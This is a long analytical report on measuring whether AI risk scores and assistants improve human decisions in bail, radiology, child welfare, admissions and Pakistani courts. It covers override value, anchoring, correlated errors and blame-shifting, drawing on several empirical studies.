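Outcomes such as missed hearings and unpaid loans can help distinguish an improving agency from a deteriorating one, but only if researchers can account for the fact that these outcomes are observed only for people who were released or given loans. In bail cases, researchers can partly correct for this by comparing judges who release different shares of similar defendants. These comparisons become harder as judges' release rates become more alike.

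### Comparing judges at the same release rate

Suppose a court has 1,000 defendants. If released, 500 of them have a 5% chance of misbehaving (missing court or committing a new offence), 300 have a 15% chance and 200 have a 40% chance. Two judges can tell these groups apart equally well. The stricter judge releases only the safest 500, and 5% of them misbehave. The more lenient judge releases the safest 800, and 8.75% misbehave ((25 + 45) / 800). The stricter judge has a lower error rate but is no better at predicting who will misbehave.

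Suppose the lenient judge starts using an AI tool. Her release rate falls from 80% to 50%, and misconduct among the people she releases falls from 8.75% to 7%. Her choices have become worse, even though the drop in misconduct makes the tool look helpful. If she could still tell the groups apart as well as before, releasing 50% would have brought misconduct down to 5%. To detect a change in accuracy, researchers need to compare error rates at the same release rate.

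### Skill and preference among radiologists

Doctors can also differ because some are more accurate or because some are more willing to risk a false alarm. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, developed a way to separate skill from preference and applied it to radiologists who diagnose pneumonia. If the radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in preference, those who diagnosed pneumonia more often would miss fewer cases. But Chan, in *Selection with Skills*, reports that radiologists with higher diagnosis rates also had higher false omission rates, meaning that a larger share of the patients they cleared had pneumonia. Differences in preference alone cannot explain that pattern if the radiologists see similar patients.

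Chan and colleagues studied more than four million potential pneumonia cases and estimate that differences in skill can explain 39% of the variation in radiologists' diagnoses. For missed cases, the figure is nearly 80%, according to SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute. Both percentages depend on a model of how radiologists decide, because random assignment of patients narrows the possible combinations of skill and preference but cannot identify a single one.

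The model also explains why less skilled radiologists diagnose pneumonia more often. Radiologists seem to consider a missed case worse than a false alarm, so those who are worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones diagnose it in more of the doubtful cases.

Suppose two radiologists each see 1,000 similar patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia, and a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The table shows what happens if each radiologist diagnoses pneumonia in 15% or 30% of patients. The harm is ten times the number of missed cases plus the number of false alarms.

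| | Diagnosis rate | Missed cases | False alarms | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More skilled radiologist | 15% | 10 | 60 | 160 |
| More skilled radiologist | 30% | 5 | 205 | 255 |
| Less skilled radiologist | 15% | 45 | 95 | 545 |
| Less skilled radiologist | 30% | 20 | 220 | 420 |

If each radiologist chooses the rate that minimizes harm, the more skilled one diagnoses 15% and the less skilled one 30%, for a total harm of 580. A hospital manager who notices the gap might order both to diagnose 15%. This would eliminate the variance between them but raise the harm to 705, because the less skilled radiologist would miss 45 cases instead of 20. Ordering both to diagnose 30% would raise the harm to 675. Chan and colleagues similarly find that policies that improve skill work better than uniform guidelines.

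An AI tool could equalise the two radiologists' diagnosis rates by helping the less skilled one read scans as well as her colleague. Both would then choose to diagnose 15% of patients, and the total harm would fall to 320. If the tool only made her diagnose fewer patients, both would still diagnose 15%, but the total harm would be 705. The hospital would need to count the missed cases to know which had happened.

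### Estimating what detained defendants would have done

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) used differences between judges to test whether overriding a risk tool improves bail decisions. They studied 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool adds up points for facts such as age and criminal history, and recommended detention in about 16% of cases. The 62 judges could override it for any reason. They detained 12% of the defendants whom the tool recommended releasing, and released 54% of those whom it recommended detaining.

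For each judge, Angelova and colleagues compared the misconduct rate among the defendants she released with what it would have been if she had released the same share but chosen those with the lowest scores. Keeping the share the same matters because a judge may override the tool only to release more or fewer people than its designers intended. If she ranks defendants by risk as the tool does, the two rates will be equal, so any difference comes from disagreeing with the tool about who is riskier. This difference is the judge's *override value*, the change in errors that her overrides cause compared with following the tool at the same overall decision rate. A positive value means her overrides added errors.

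The court's records contain the misconduct rate among people the judge released, but not the rate among people the tool would have released, because she detained some of them. Angelova and colleagues estimated the missing rate in three steps.

Angelova and colleagues first took all defendants with scores below a given cutoff, whom a court following the tool would release. They needed to know how many of them would have committed misconduct, defined as missing court or being arrested again, if judges had released them all. The court assigned cases more or less at random among the judges working at a given time, so each judge's defendants should have been about equally risky. If one judge had released everyone below the cutoff, her records would have given the answer. Where no judge had done so, they extended the trend across judges with different release rates. For example, if judges who release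 80% of the group see 12% misconduct and judges who release 90% see 13%, a straight line through those points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%.

Second, they repeated this calculation for cutoffs that would release from just under 70% to 100% of all defendants. They joined the results with straight lines to estimate the tool's misconduct rate at each judge's own release rate.

Third, they subtracted the tool's rate from each judge's rate and estimated what share of the differences were truly above zero, after allowing for luck in small caseloads.

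### What the overrides achieved

Judges' overrides of the tool raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool would have done at the same release rate, and 10% did better. About 69% of the judges would have done better by releasing the same share of defendants at random.

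These differences partly persisted over time. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, judges whose earlier cases predicted a misconduct rate one point above the tool's averaged about 0.7 points above it in the later half.

The more accurate judges overrode the tool about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar in the data the tool used. The main difference seemed to be how they used information the tool lacked. For example, judges sometimes heard a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, the less accurate judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 points, while the more accurate judges' rate barely changed. In a survey of 28 judges, the more accurate ones put more weight on matters such as mental health, drug use and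 money, and less on demographic traits such as race.

If every judge had ranked defendants by the score, the court would have avoided most judges' harmful overrides but also lost the helpful overrides of a few. Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into those at least 90% likely to be worse than the tool and the rest. The first group's overrides raised misconduct by an average of 3.5 points, and the second group's lowered it by 1.5. Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 points on average across both groups, which implies that the second group decided roughly 22% of the cases. Making every judge follow the tool's ranking would therefore have reduced misconduct by 2.4 points, compared with about 2.7 if only the first group had to follow it.

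The most accurate of these arrangements would let some judges depart from the tool, so it would not be the most uniform. But the extra gain is only about 0.3 points, and the court would have to know which judges to exempt. Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify them.

The estimated gain of 2.4 points also does not depend on judges' release rates becoming more alike. The calculation changes whom each judge releases but keeps her release rate the same, and those rates ranged from just over 70% to more than 95%. Decisions in this court could therefore have become more accurate without any fall in the variance between judges.

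These results compare judges who had the tool with the tool alone, so they do not show whether judges were more accurate than before the city introduced a tool. To find out, researchers could calculate scores for defendants from before the introduction and check whether judges' errors have since shrunk relative to the tool's.

### How secure are the findings?

The method depends on the extrapolation being accurate, but the reported averages allow a rough check that does not use it. They imply that misconduct was about 14% among released defendants whom the tool had recommended releasing, and about 29% among those it had recommended detaining. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. If the judges had followed every recommendation, they would have released about 84%. For that policy to have produced the same 15.9% misconduct rate, about 27% of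 the defendants whom the judges detained against the tool's recommendation would have had to commit misconduct if released. The judges would have needed to pick out people nearly twice as risky as the defendants they released in line with the tool's recommendation.

Angelova and colleagues estimated that releasing defendants at this rate using the tool would lead to a misconduct rate of 13.8%. When they allowed the trend to curve, the estimate fell to 12.8%, which would make the judges look worse. In another test, they extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff and considered the best and worst cases for the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool.

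The finding that most judges did worse than chance is less secure. It rests on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if the court had released everyone. Since the rate among those released was 15.9%, the estimate implies a rate of only about 9% among those detained, which would mean that judges detained safer people than they released. But the 14.7% has a standard error of one point, which becomes about six points in the rate for the 17% of defendants who were detained. The detained defendants could easily have been as risky as the released ones, or riskier.

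The method also assumes that researchers know what the judges were trying to achieve. The law in this city allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but a judge might reasonably worry more about violence than about a missed hearing. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each type of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool. When they split defendants separately by race, age, education and seriousness of charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in every group. The less accurate judges also didn't seem to be sacrificing accuracy for racial equality, since judges who were more accurate than the tool tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

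Sentencing is harder to assess this way because judges may legitimately consider punishment and other aims as well as future crime. The judge may have had a different reason for a sentence that looks like a mistake in the reoffending data.

Even in bail cases, a low misconduct rate among released defendants may not mean that the judge predicts well. The more accurate judges were 12.8 percentage points more likely to order pretrial supervision and 9.3 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions. If those measures prevented misconduct, some of these judges' apparent skill at choosing whom to release came from helping defendants avoid it.

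### Less variance leaves less evidence

The extrapolation works because some judges release people whom others would detain. If a tool makes judges' decisions more alike, researchers have less information to tell whether the tool helped.

The size of the problem depends on how far the judges' release rates vary. Suppose 60 judges release an average of 83% of the defendants below a cutoff, with a standard deviation of 6 points, and chance adds an error of about 3 points to each judge's measured misconduct rate. The standard error of the estimate for a release rate of 100% is:

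3 × √(1/60 + 17² / (60 × 6²)) ≈ 1.2 points

The 17 is the gap between the average release rate and 100%. If the standard deviation halves to 3 points, the variance between deciders falls to a quarter, as in both hypothetical courts that gave the score a weight of 0.5. The standard error then rises to about 2.2 points. An effect as large as the 2.4 points that Angelova and colleagues found would be hard to distinguish from chance.

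If the judges did not differ at all, researchers would have to consider every possible outcome for the detained defendants. When Angelova and colleagues ignored the differences between judges in their own data, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

What researchers can learn from outcomes also depends on how the judges converge. If they all release nearly everyone with a low score, researchers will see almost all of those defendants' outcomes and will hardly need to extrapolate. But if they all detain everyone with a high score, nobody will find out how many of those people would have behaved well, so the tool's mistakes about them will not appear in the data. The court could keep detaining a group of fairly safe defendants while its records showed falling misconduct and close agreement between judges.

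Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that this lack of data also affects what algorithms can learn. His model and evidence concern the screening of job applications. When people decide inconsistently, they sometimes accept candidates they would usually reject, which creates something like an accidental experiment. An algorithm trained on the results can learn that the usual rejections were mistaken. Cowgill's model predicts that an algorithm can remove human biases only if past decisions were inconsistent enough, and that it will otherwise repeat or worsen them.

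Suppose a company's recruiters distrust graduates of a little-known college, and 10,000 of them apply. If the recruiters reject them all, the company will have no evidence that the college's graduates can do the job. If the recruiters are inconsistent and hire 5%, the company will have 500 people to assess. It may find that they do as well as other hires, and a new algorithm can learn from that. If the recruiters all follow a tool that has copied their old distrust and rejects every applicant from the college, the company will have no performance data with which to correct the next version.

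Noise does harm, because inconsistent recruiters also reject good candidates and accept bad ones. An organisation can get information similar to what noise provides by deliberately deciding a few borderline cases at random. It can also withhold the tool from some cases, as the Wisconsin court did. Doing so before everyone adopts the tool would preserve a comparison it may be unable to recreate later.

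### What appeal rates can show

Many decisions have no later event like a missed hearing or an unpaid loan to show whether they were right. When a judge rules on which neighbour owns a field, researchers may have to rely on weaker signs of quality, such as whether the loser appeals.

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) used appeals as outcome data in a trial of JudgeGPT, an AI assistant for Pakistan's trial courts. JudgeGPT is a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, with a searchable collection of about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and laws. It responds to each judge's prompts rather than giving every judge the same score for a case. Judges mostly asked it to explain the law, summarise documents or improve their writing, but about a fifth of their prompts asked for more, such as an assessment of the right decision or a draft order with little input from the judge.

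Mehmood and colleagues randomly divided 1,559 judges into three groups. One group of 1,197 received JudgeGPT and training in using it. Another 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the remaining 182 took the general course without the tool. The court records cover whole districts, so the researchers compared districts by the share of their judges who had received JudgeGPT and its training in the first wave, in March 2024. In a district with the median share, about 20%, courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases that year, an increase of 6.3%.

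If the whole increase came from the trained judges, they must have resolved about 32% more cases (6.3% / 20%), a very large effect. Judges volunteered for the programme, so a district's share of trained judges depended on how many signed up as well as on random assignment. Districts with many volunteers may have differed in other ways. Mehmood and colleagues found no sign of such differences before the trial, but they have only one year of results after it.

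An increase in resolved cases does not show whether the decisions were right, so the researchers also looked at appeals. There were about 19.4 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases on average. A rise of 20 percentage points in the share of trained judges reduced that figure by about 0.15, or less than 1%. The reduction was marginally significant in the main analysis, but not after the strictest corrections for testing several outcomes. The result is some evidence against a large rise in appeals and very weak evidence of a fall.

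Even a clear fall in appeals would be hard to interpret. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 decisions are wrong, and that losers appeal 10% of the wrong decisions and 1% of the right ones. That makes 19 appeals. Now suppose that wrong decisions rise to 150, but a chatbot helps judges write more convincing judgments, so losers appeal only 7% of the wrong ones. There will still be 19 appeals, although judges are making 50% more mistakes. This is a realistic concern for JudgeGPT, because the training led judges to use it more for improving their text.

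Timing can also lower the appeal rate. If a court resolves 6.3% more cases in a year but any appeals from the extra cases arrive the next year, the rate will fall from 19.4 to about 18.2 per 1,000 even if the decisions are no better. That fall of 1.2 is several times larger than the one Mehmood and colleagues estimated. The extra cases may also have been simple ones that nobody would have appealed.

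Mehmood and colleagues also used an AI model to compare judgments that the same judge had written before and after the trial began. The model rated the later ones better about 59% of the time for judges who had received JudgeGPT with training and 42% of the time for judges without the tool, though the estimate is imprecise. Two experienced Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices about 71% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other. The comparison covered clarity, use of facts and legal reasoning, so it may measure how well a judge defends a decision, and a well-argued judgment can still favour the wrong side.

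The researchers could not yet see how often higher courts reversed the decisions, because appeals can take years. Reversals would be more informative than appeals, but they also depend on which losing parties appeal, and they measure only whether a second judge agrees with the first. In the Pakistani data, other judges in the same trial-court system hear the appeals, and some of them may also use JudgeGPT. If it gives both judges the same wrong account of the law, the appeal will fail and the decision will look sound in the records.

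A court could get better evidence by having experienced judges re-decide a random sample of resolved cases, including ones nobody appealed, without using the tool or seeing the original judgment. These judges would also make mistakes, but not because they had read the same AI-generated answer.

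## Are deciders anchoring on the score?

Some deciders anchor on the score, especially inexperienced ones, but heavy reliance doesn't show this by itself, since an accurate score deserves a lot of weight. Better outcomes don't rule out anchoring either, because people who rely too much on a good score may still decide better than they did alone. The main test is to look at cases where the score is wrong, or where chance determined which of two scores the decider saw.

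### How the test works

Suppose doctors read X-rays with an AI tool that is right 90% of the time. Each doctor finds half the images clear and half doubtful. Unaided, she reads 95% of the clear images and 55% of the doubtful ones correctly, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. When she and the AI disagree about a doubtful image, the AI is right about 88% of the time, so she should follow it. When they disagree about a clear image, she is right about 68% of the time, so she should keep her own answer.

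A doctor who does this will repeat all of the AI's errors on doubtful images and 5% of those on clear ones, or 52.5% of its errors overall. She isn't anchoring, because she had no way of knowing which doubtful images the AI had misread. An anchored colleague who always follows the AI will repeat all of its errors.

Outcome data would barely distinguish these two doctors. Without the AI, each judges 75% of images correctly. With it, the doctor who weighs the evidence judges 92.5% correctly, and her anchored colleague 90%.

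Case-level agreement distinguishes anchored doctors from those who weigh the evidence much better, provided that researchers examine the AI's errors separately. If different doctors find different images clear, two who weigh the evidence will agree on about 95% of the images the AI gets right but only about 50% of those it gets wrong. Two anchored doctors will agree on every image, including those the AI gets wrong.

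Researchers also need to know how deciders would have handled the same cases unaided. AI tools tend to fail on hard cases, which people may also get wrong on their own. If 60% of doctors would have missed a fracture without help, and 70% miss it when the AI also misses it, the AI's error accounts for only about ten percentage points of that 70%.

### Better readings and copied mistakes

Doctors who check for abnormalities in unborn babies often disagree about ultrasound images. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026) asked 13 American physicians to read 750 still images. Of these, 250 showed one of eight abnormal findings, such as misplaced heart vessels. Each physician read every image once unaided and once with an AI tool, at least 28 days apart.

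The physicians agreed more with one another when they used the AI. Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 if two readers rank the images in the same order of suspicion and 0 if their rankings are unrelated, rose from 0.26 to 0.72. Their accuracy also improved, with the AUC, the probability that a reader rates an abnormal image as more suspicious than a normal one, rising from 0.69 to 0.91. The share of abnormal images they caught rose from 54.2% to 88.5%, and the share of normal images they wrongly flagged fell from 19.3% to 12.1%. Since a third of the images were abnormal, these rates imply that the physicians misread about 28% of images unaided and 12% with the AI.

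The AI itself was wrong in 12% of cases. Of these errors, 26% were misses and 64% were false alarms. The physicians followed the AI in 70% of its misses and 76% of its false alarms, so the share of all readings that repeated an AI error was about:

12% × (26% × 70% + 64% × 76%) ≈ 8%

The misses and false alarms add up to only 90% of the errors. The other 10% may be images that the AI could not analyse, which was a possible result for two of the eight findings. If that 10% were instead misses and false alarms in the same proportions as the rest, about 9% of readings would have repeated an error. The paper also gives three different figures for the share of false alarms that physicians rejected (30%, 24% and 23%), and only the 24% matches the 76% they followed.

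On these figures, between two-thirds and three-quarters of the mistakes that physicians still made with the AI were copies of its mistakes. Physicians using the AI were about as accurate as the AI alone. They corrected some of its errors, but seem to have added about as many by rejecting its correct answers.

Some of this copying was probably anchoring. Physicians raised false alarms on 19% of normal images when unaided, and on 76% of the normal images that the AI had wrongly flagged. Those images were probably harder than average, but they would have to be much harder to explain the whole gap. The evidence from misses is weaker. Physicians missed 46% of abnormal images when unaided and 70% of those that the AI missed, and harder images could more easily explain that gap. The AI was also far more accurate than the unaided physicians, so a physician who couldn't tell its right answers from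 its wrong ones would have done best to follow them all.

The study's design may make the AI's judgement look more helpful than it was. When reading unaided, the physicians reported any abnormality they noticed, without knowing which eight counted. The AI displayed the relevant findings for each image, so a printed checklist might have produced part of the rise in agreement and accuracy. Some of the authors work for Sonio, which makes the tool.

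### Experience and false alarms

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) compared how radiologists judged the same AI errors with and without the AI's help. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) in 20 brain scans. In ten of the scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm. The three readers at each level of experience together gave 30 ratings of these false alarms.

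| Readers | Rated "certainly absent" without AI | Rated "certainly absent" with AI | Recommended follow-up without AI | Recommended follow-up with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

Without the AI, the inexperienced readers dismissed these harmless features as well as the others did, so the difficulty of the images cannot explain why they changed their minds. The AI also made the three groups less alike. Each group was certain that there was no aneurysm in 60–63% of its ratings without the AI, but with it the figure ranged from 23% to 63% across the groups.

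The level of agreement among the inexperienced readers would have been a poor warning sign. If all three had recommended follow-up at the group's average rate, any two of them would have agreed about 56% of the time without the AI and 61% with it. But with the AI, they would mostly have agreed on an unnecessary examination instead of agreeing that the patient needed no follow-up.

The inexperienced readers also had good reason to take the AI seriously, since they found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. The experiment encouraged trust by showing readers five correct AI findings beforehand and telling them to look at the AI's marks first. With only three readers in each group, one unusually trusting person could account for much of the difference. Two radiologists said legal risk would make them follow up AI findings they doubted, so the extra follow-up may partly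 reflect fear of blame.

Experience gave less protection in a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* The 27 radiologists thought they were using a new AI product, but the researchers had made up its suggestions. The first ten were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The drop in each group overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions probably raised accuracy above what the radiologists would have achieved alone.

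### Miscalculated scores in child welfare

A software fault in Allegheny County's child-welfare tool created a similar test with real families. The tool sometimes entered zeros in place of facts about a family, so call screeners saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions up to the end of 2017.

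Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15 out of 20, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. If they had simply believed the score, they would have investigated reports with the same displayed score equally often, whether it was right or wrong. Their suspicions were usually well founded, since after an investigation, staff accepted more than half of the underrated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others.

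The screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high. The tool labelled its highest-risk reports as mandatory investigations, which screeners could decline only with a supervisor's approval. They investigated 66% of all the reports that carried the label, including 57% of those that carried it by mistake. The rate for correctly labelled reports was probably about 71%, because that was the rate for all reports that should have had the label, and it hardly varied with the score shown. The screeners therefore seem to have distinguished correct labels from mistaken ones to some extent, but they still investigated most of the mistakenly labelled reports. This could be anchoring, but the need for a supervisor's approval may also have discouraged overrides, and some of the families may have needed a visit anyway.

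The screeners were unusually well equipped to catch errors because they could look up the correct records in the county's database and had learned to assess reports before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool's launch would do as well. Their analysis pools all the screeners' decisions, so it does not show whether individual screeners noticed the same errors.

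A later trial in another county shows that a tool can improve decisions without pulling them towards the score, though it did not test wrong scores. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave teams of social workers access to a similar score for a random selection of reported families. Children in that group later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group. Yet the teams investigated no more families overall, and no more of the children with high scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score led them to pay more attention to information it did not capture, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. The teams usually had about five members, so one person could question another's reading of the score.

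### Two scores for the same applicant

Researchers can't ethically give officials scores they know to be wrong about real people. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, avoided this problem by using two models that were about equally accurate but often disagreed. Both predicted whether a selective American university would admit an applicant, and gave the result as a score from 1 to 10. One model was trained on one year of past decisions and the other on two. Their scores differed for 73% of 19,545 applicants, by an average of about two points in those cases. For each applicant, admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random.

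If an applicant scores 7 on one model and 5 on the other, the difference comes from the choice of training data, not the applicant. Officers who anchored on the score would admit more applicants when they saw the higher score. This version of the test also works for decisions with no agreed right answer, because it measures only whether the decision changes with the score.

Where the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.0% of applicants when officers saw the lower score and 4.4% when they saw the higher one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant, and it did not grow steadily with the gap between the two scores. The experiment rules out strong anchoring, but an effect of one percentage point remains possible, which would raise an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter.

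The officers may have ignored the score, or they may have used it sensibly and disregarded small differences. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine which from their design. The university had presented the score as a rough guide to where officers should focus, and the officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read. Officials who see little except a score may be easier to sway.

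The experiment also cannot detect mistakes that the models share. Their scores had a correlation of 0.75, so they rated many applicants similarly. If both underrated students from small rural schools, officers who followed either score would make the same mistake, and switching between the models would not reveal it.

### Why shared errors weaken second opinions

Hospitals and courts often guard against mistakes by asking a second person. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) explains that a majority vote improves on individual decisions if each person does better than chance and their errors are not highly correlated. Showing everyone the same score can make their errors more correlated.

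Suppose an AI tool is wrong on 12% of images and readers repeat three-quarters of its errors. They also make a few errors of their own, so each reader is wrong on 12% of images overall, roughly as in the ultrasound study. If the readers' errors were independent, a majority vote of three readers would be wrong on about 4% of images. Because the readers share the tool's errors, the vote is wrong on about 10%. When one reader makes a mistake, a second makes the same mistake about 57% of the time, compared with 12% if their errors were independent.

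*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent opinions a group of *n* people is worth when their errors have a correlation of γ:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ)

In this example γ is about 0.51, so three readers are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/γ, so even a hundred readers would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

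The readers are still better off with the tool. Unaided physicians in the ultrasound study misread 28% of images, and a majority vote of three such physicians would be wrong on about 19% of images even if their errors were independent. But if two doctors have seen the same AI output, a hospital may place too much confidence in their agreement.

AI can also make errors less alike, because people who work without it often make the same mistakes. In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 336 medical trainees in China to four groups of 84. The trainees diagnosed lung cancer from 30 scans. For every mistake a trainee made, the researchers counted how many others in the group had misdiagnosed the same scan. The average was 47.1 in the group that never had AI and 25.7 in the group that had it during the diagnoses.

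This common-error score falls somewhat whenever mistakes become rarer, and the AI raised the trainees' accuracy from 67.8% to 75.5%. But if every trainee had been equally likely to misread every scan, the score would have fallen only from about 27 to 20. The actual fall was more than three times as large. A second measure is how far the accuracy of three-person majority votes falls below what it would be if the trainees' errors were independent. This shortfall was 5.1 percentage points without AI and 2.3 with it.

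The trainees avoided shared errors because they didn't simply copy the AI. The AI read 25 of the 30 scans correctly. Trainees gave a different answer 67% of the time when it was wrong and 23% of the time when it was right. Unaided trainees had tended to misread the same scans as one another. The AI seems to have corrected many of those mistakes, and different trainees then rejected its correct answers on different scans.

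Trainees who had the AI both in a short training workshop and during the diagnoses were right 81.3% of the time individually. The AI alone would have been right 83.3% of the time, so rejecting its good advice made them less accurate. But majority votes of three trainees were right 88.8% of the time, whereas if all the trainees had copied the AI, those votes would have been right only 83.3% of the time.

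The shortfall in trainees' majority votes depended on when they had the AI's help. Trainees who had the AI only in the workshop became more accurate, but their shortfall rose from 5.1 points to 6.4, perhaps because they had all learned from the same AI-annotated examples. In a second experiment, trainees used the AI for 15 scans and then did the next 15 without it. On those later scans, their shortfall was 2.6 points, half that of trainees who had never had the AI.

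These results may not apply to ordinary work. Unlike Kim and colleagues, who prepared their readers with correct examples only, He and colleagues told the trainees that the AI could be wrong and offered prizes to the best performers. The AI also made only five errors, so a few unusual scans could have strongly influenced the results.

Experienced doctors can also converge while rejecting many of a tool's errors. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, radiologists looked for fractures in children with brittle bones, and their agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.74 with AI. At least five of the radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 instances, and they were right in 76 of them. This is good evidence that they did not follow it blindly. But the count leaves out the errors that most of them accepted, so it doesn't show what share of the AI's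 errors they caught.

Using several AI tools may do little to keep people's errors independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three now outdated models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to forecast 568 questions from the prediction website Metaculus. The models came from three different companies, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro estimates that the three are worth about 1.3 independent forecasters, but the formula above gives about 1.2.

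Spiro then looked for signs that these errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the website's combined human forecast moved slightly towards the models' answers. But it was also moving towards the truth. Once he allowed for that, the models' apparent influence was small and not statistically significant. He also found no fall in variance.

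This is weak evidence that people are immune. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. The later forecasts were the first recorded after 1 February 2023, when few people could have relied on chatbots for long and none of the three models existed. The study also measured the variance of the combined forecasts, so it doesn't show whether individual forecasters had become more alike.

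The human forecasts from before ChatGPT also complicate the search for shared errors, because people already tended to overestimate the same kinds of events as the models later did, especially in technology. The comparison covers only five subject areas, but Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. If so, forecasters could make the same mistakes as a model without having consulted one. To blame a tool for a shared error, researchers need to know how common the error was before people had it.

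## Are deciders following the score to protect themselves from blame?

Fear of blame probably explains some of a score's influence, but researchers have yet to measure how much. After Kentucky began recommending release without money bail for most defendants, judges ordered such release more often, even though the recommendation added no information about any defendant's risk. They may have felt safer because the legislature would share the blame if a defendant reoffended. They may also have deferred to the legislature, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing.

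### Changing a decision without changing a belief

An anchored judge overestimates how informative the score is, but a judge who conforms defensively may follow it even when she thinks it is wrong. The legal report *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) mentions that people may follow a computer's advice either because it seems infallible or because they want to reduce their own responsibility.

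*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that officials who decide on bail or loans usually see their mistakes only after a lenient decision. A recommendation can change who takes the blame for those visible mistakes. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) gives examples of blame shifting away from officials and toward them. During attempts at bail reform in New York, judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal after a man freed on low bail killed someone, partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment.

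Albright models a judge who chooses between requiring money bail and releasing the defendant without it. The judge cares only about her reputation. Money bail may keep the defendant in jail, which has some cost for her, but if he pays and then misbehaves, her caution looks justified and she loses nothing. If she releases him without money bail and he misbehaves, it looks like her mistake. She therefore requires money bail when:

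chance of detention × cost of detention < chance of misconduct × cost of misconduct

Suppose money bail leads to detention half the time, and a judge counts each detention as a loss of 2 and misconduct after a lenient decision as a loss of 10. Money bail then has an expected loss of 1, so she requires it whenever the risk of misconduct exceeds 10%. If a recommendation to release halves her loss from misconduct to 5, her threshold rises to 20%. A defendant with a 15% risk now avoids money bail, although her estimate of his risk hasn't changed.

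This kind of protection doesn't necessarily make judges more alike. A colleague who gives each detention a weight of 4 would have a threshold of 20% without the recommendation and 40% with it. If defendants' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 30%, the first judge's rate of release without money bail rises from a third to two-thirds, and her colleague's from two-thirds to 100%. The recommendation has changed a third of each judge's decisions, but the gap between them is the same. If the recommendation removed more of the blame, the gap would shrink, because the first judge's rate would keep rising while her colleague's stayed at 100%.

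### Kentucky's test

Researchers can rarely separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the score behind it, because most courts introduce both at once. Kentucky introduced them separately. From March 2011, court staff calculated a defendant's risk by adding points for 12 facts, such as a pending case or a missed court date. Totals of 0–5 counted as low risk, 6–13 as moderate and 14–24 as high. When staff phoned a judge about bail, they could mention the risk level but did not give the points. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk ones. Staff calculated risk the same way until mid-2013.

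If recommendations affect judges only by informing them, this one should have changed nothing, because judges could already hear the risk levels. If recommendations reduce the consequences judges face for a mistake, release without money bail should have become more common only for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

Albright analysed about 131,000 first bail decisions from before and after the law. Before the law, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Afterwards, that share rose by about 15 percentage points, or about 50%, relative to the share for high-risk defendants, which barely changed. Judges still went against the lenient recommendation in roughly half of cases.

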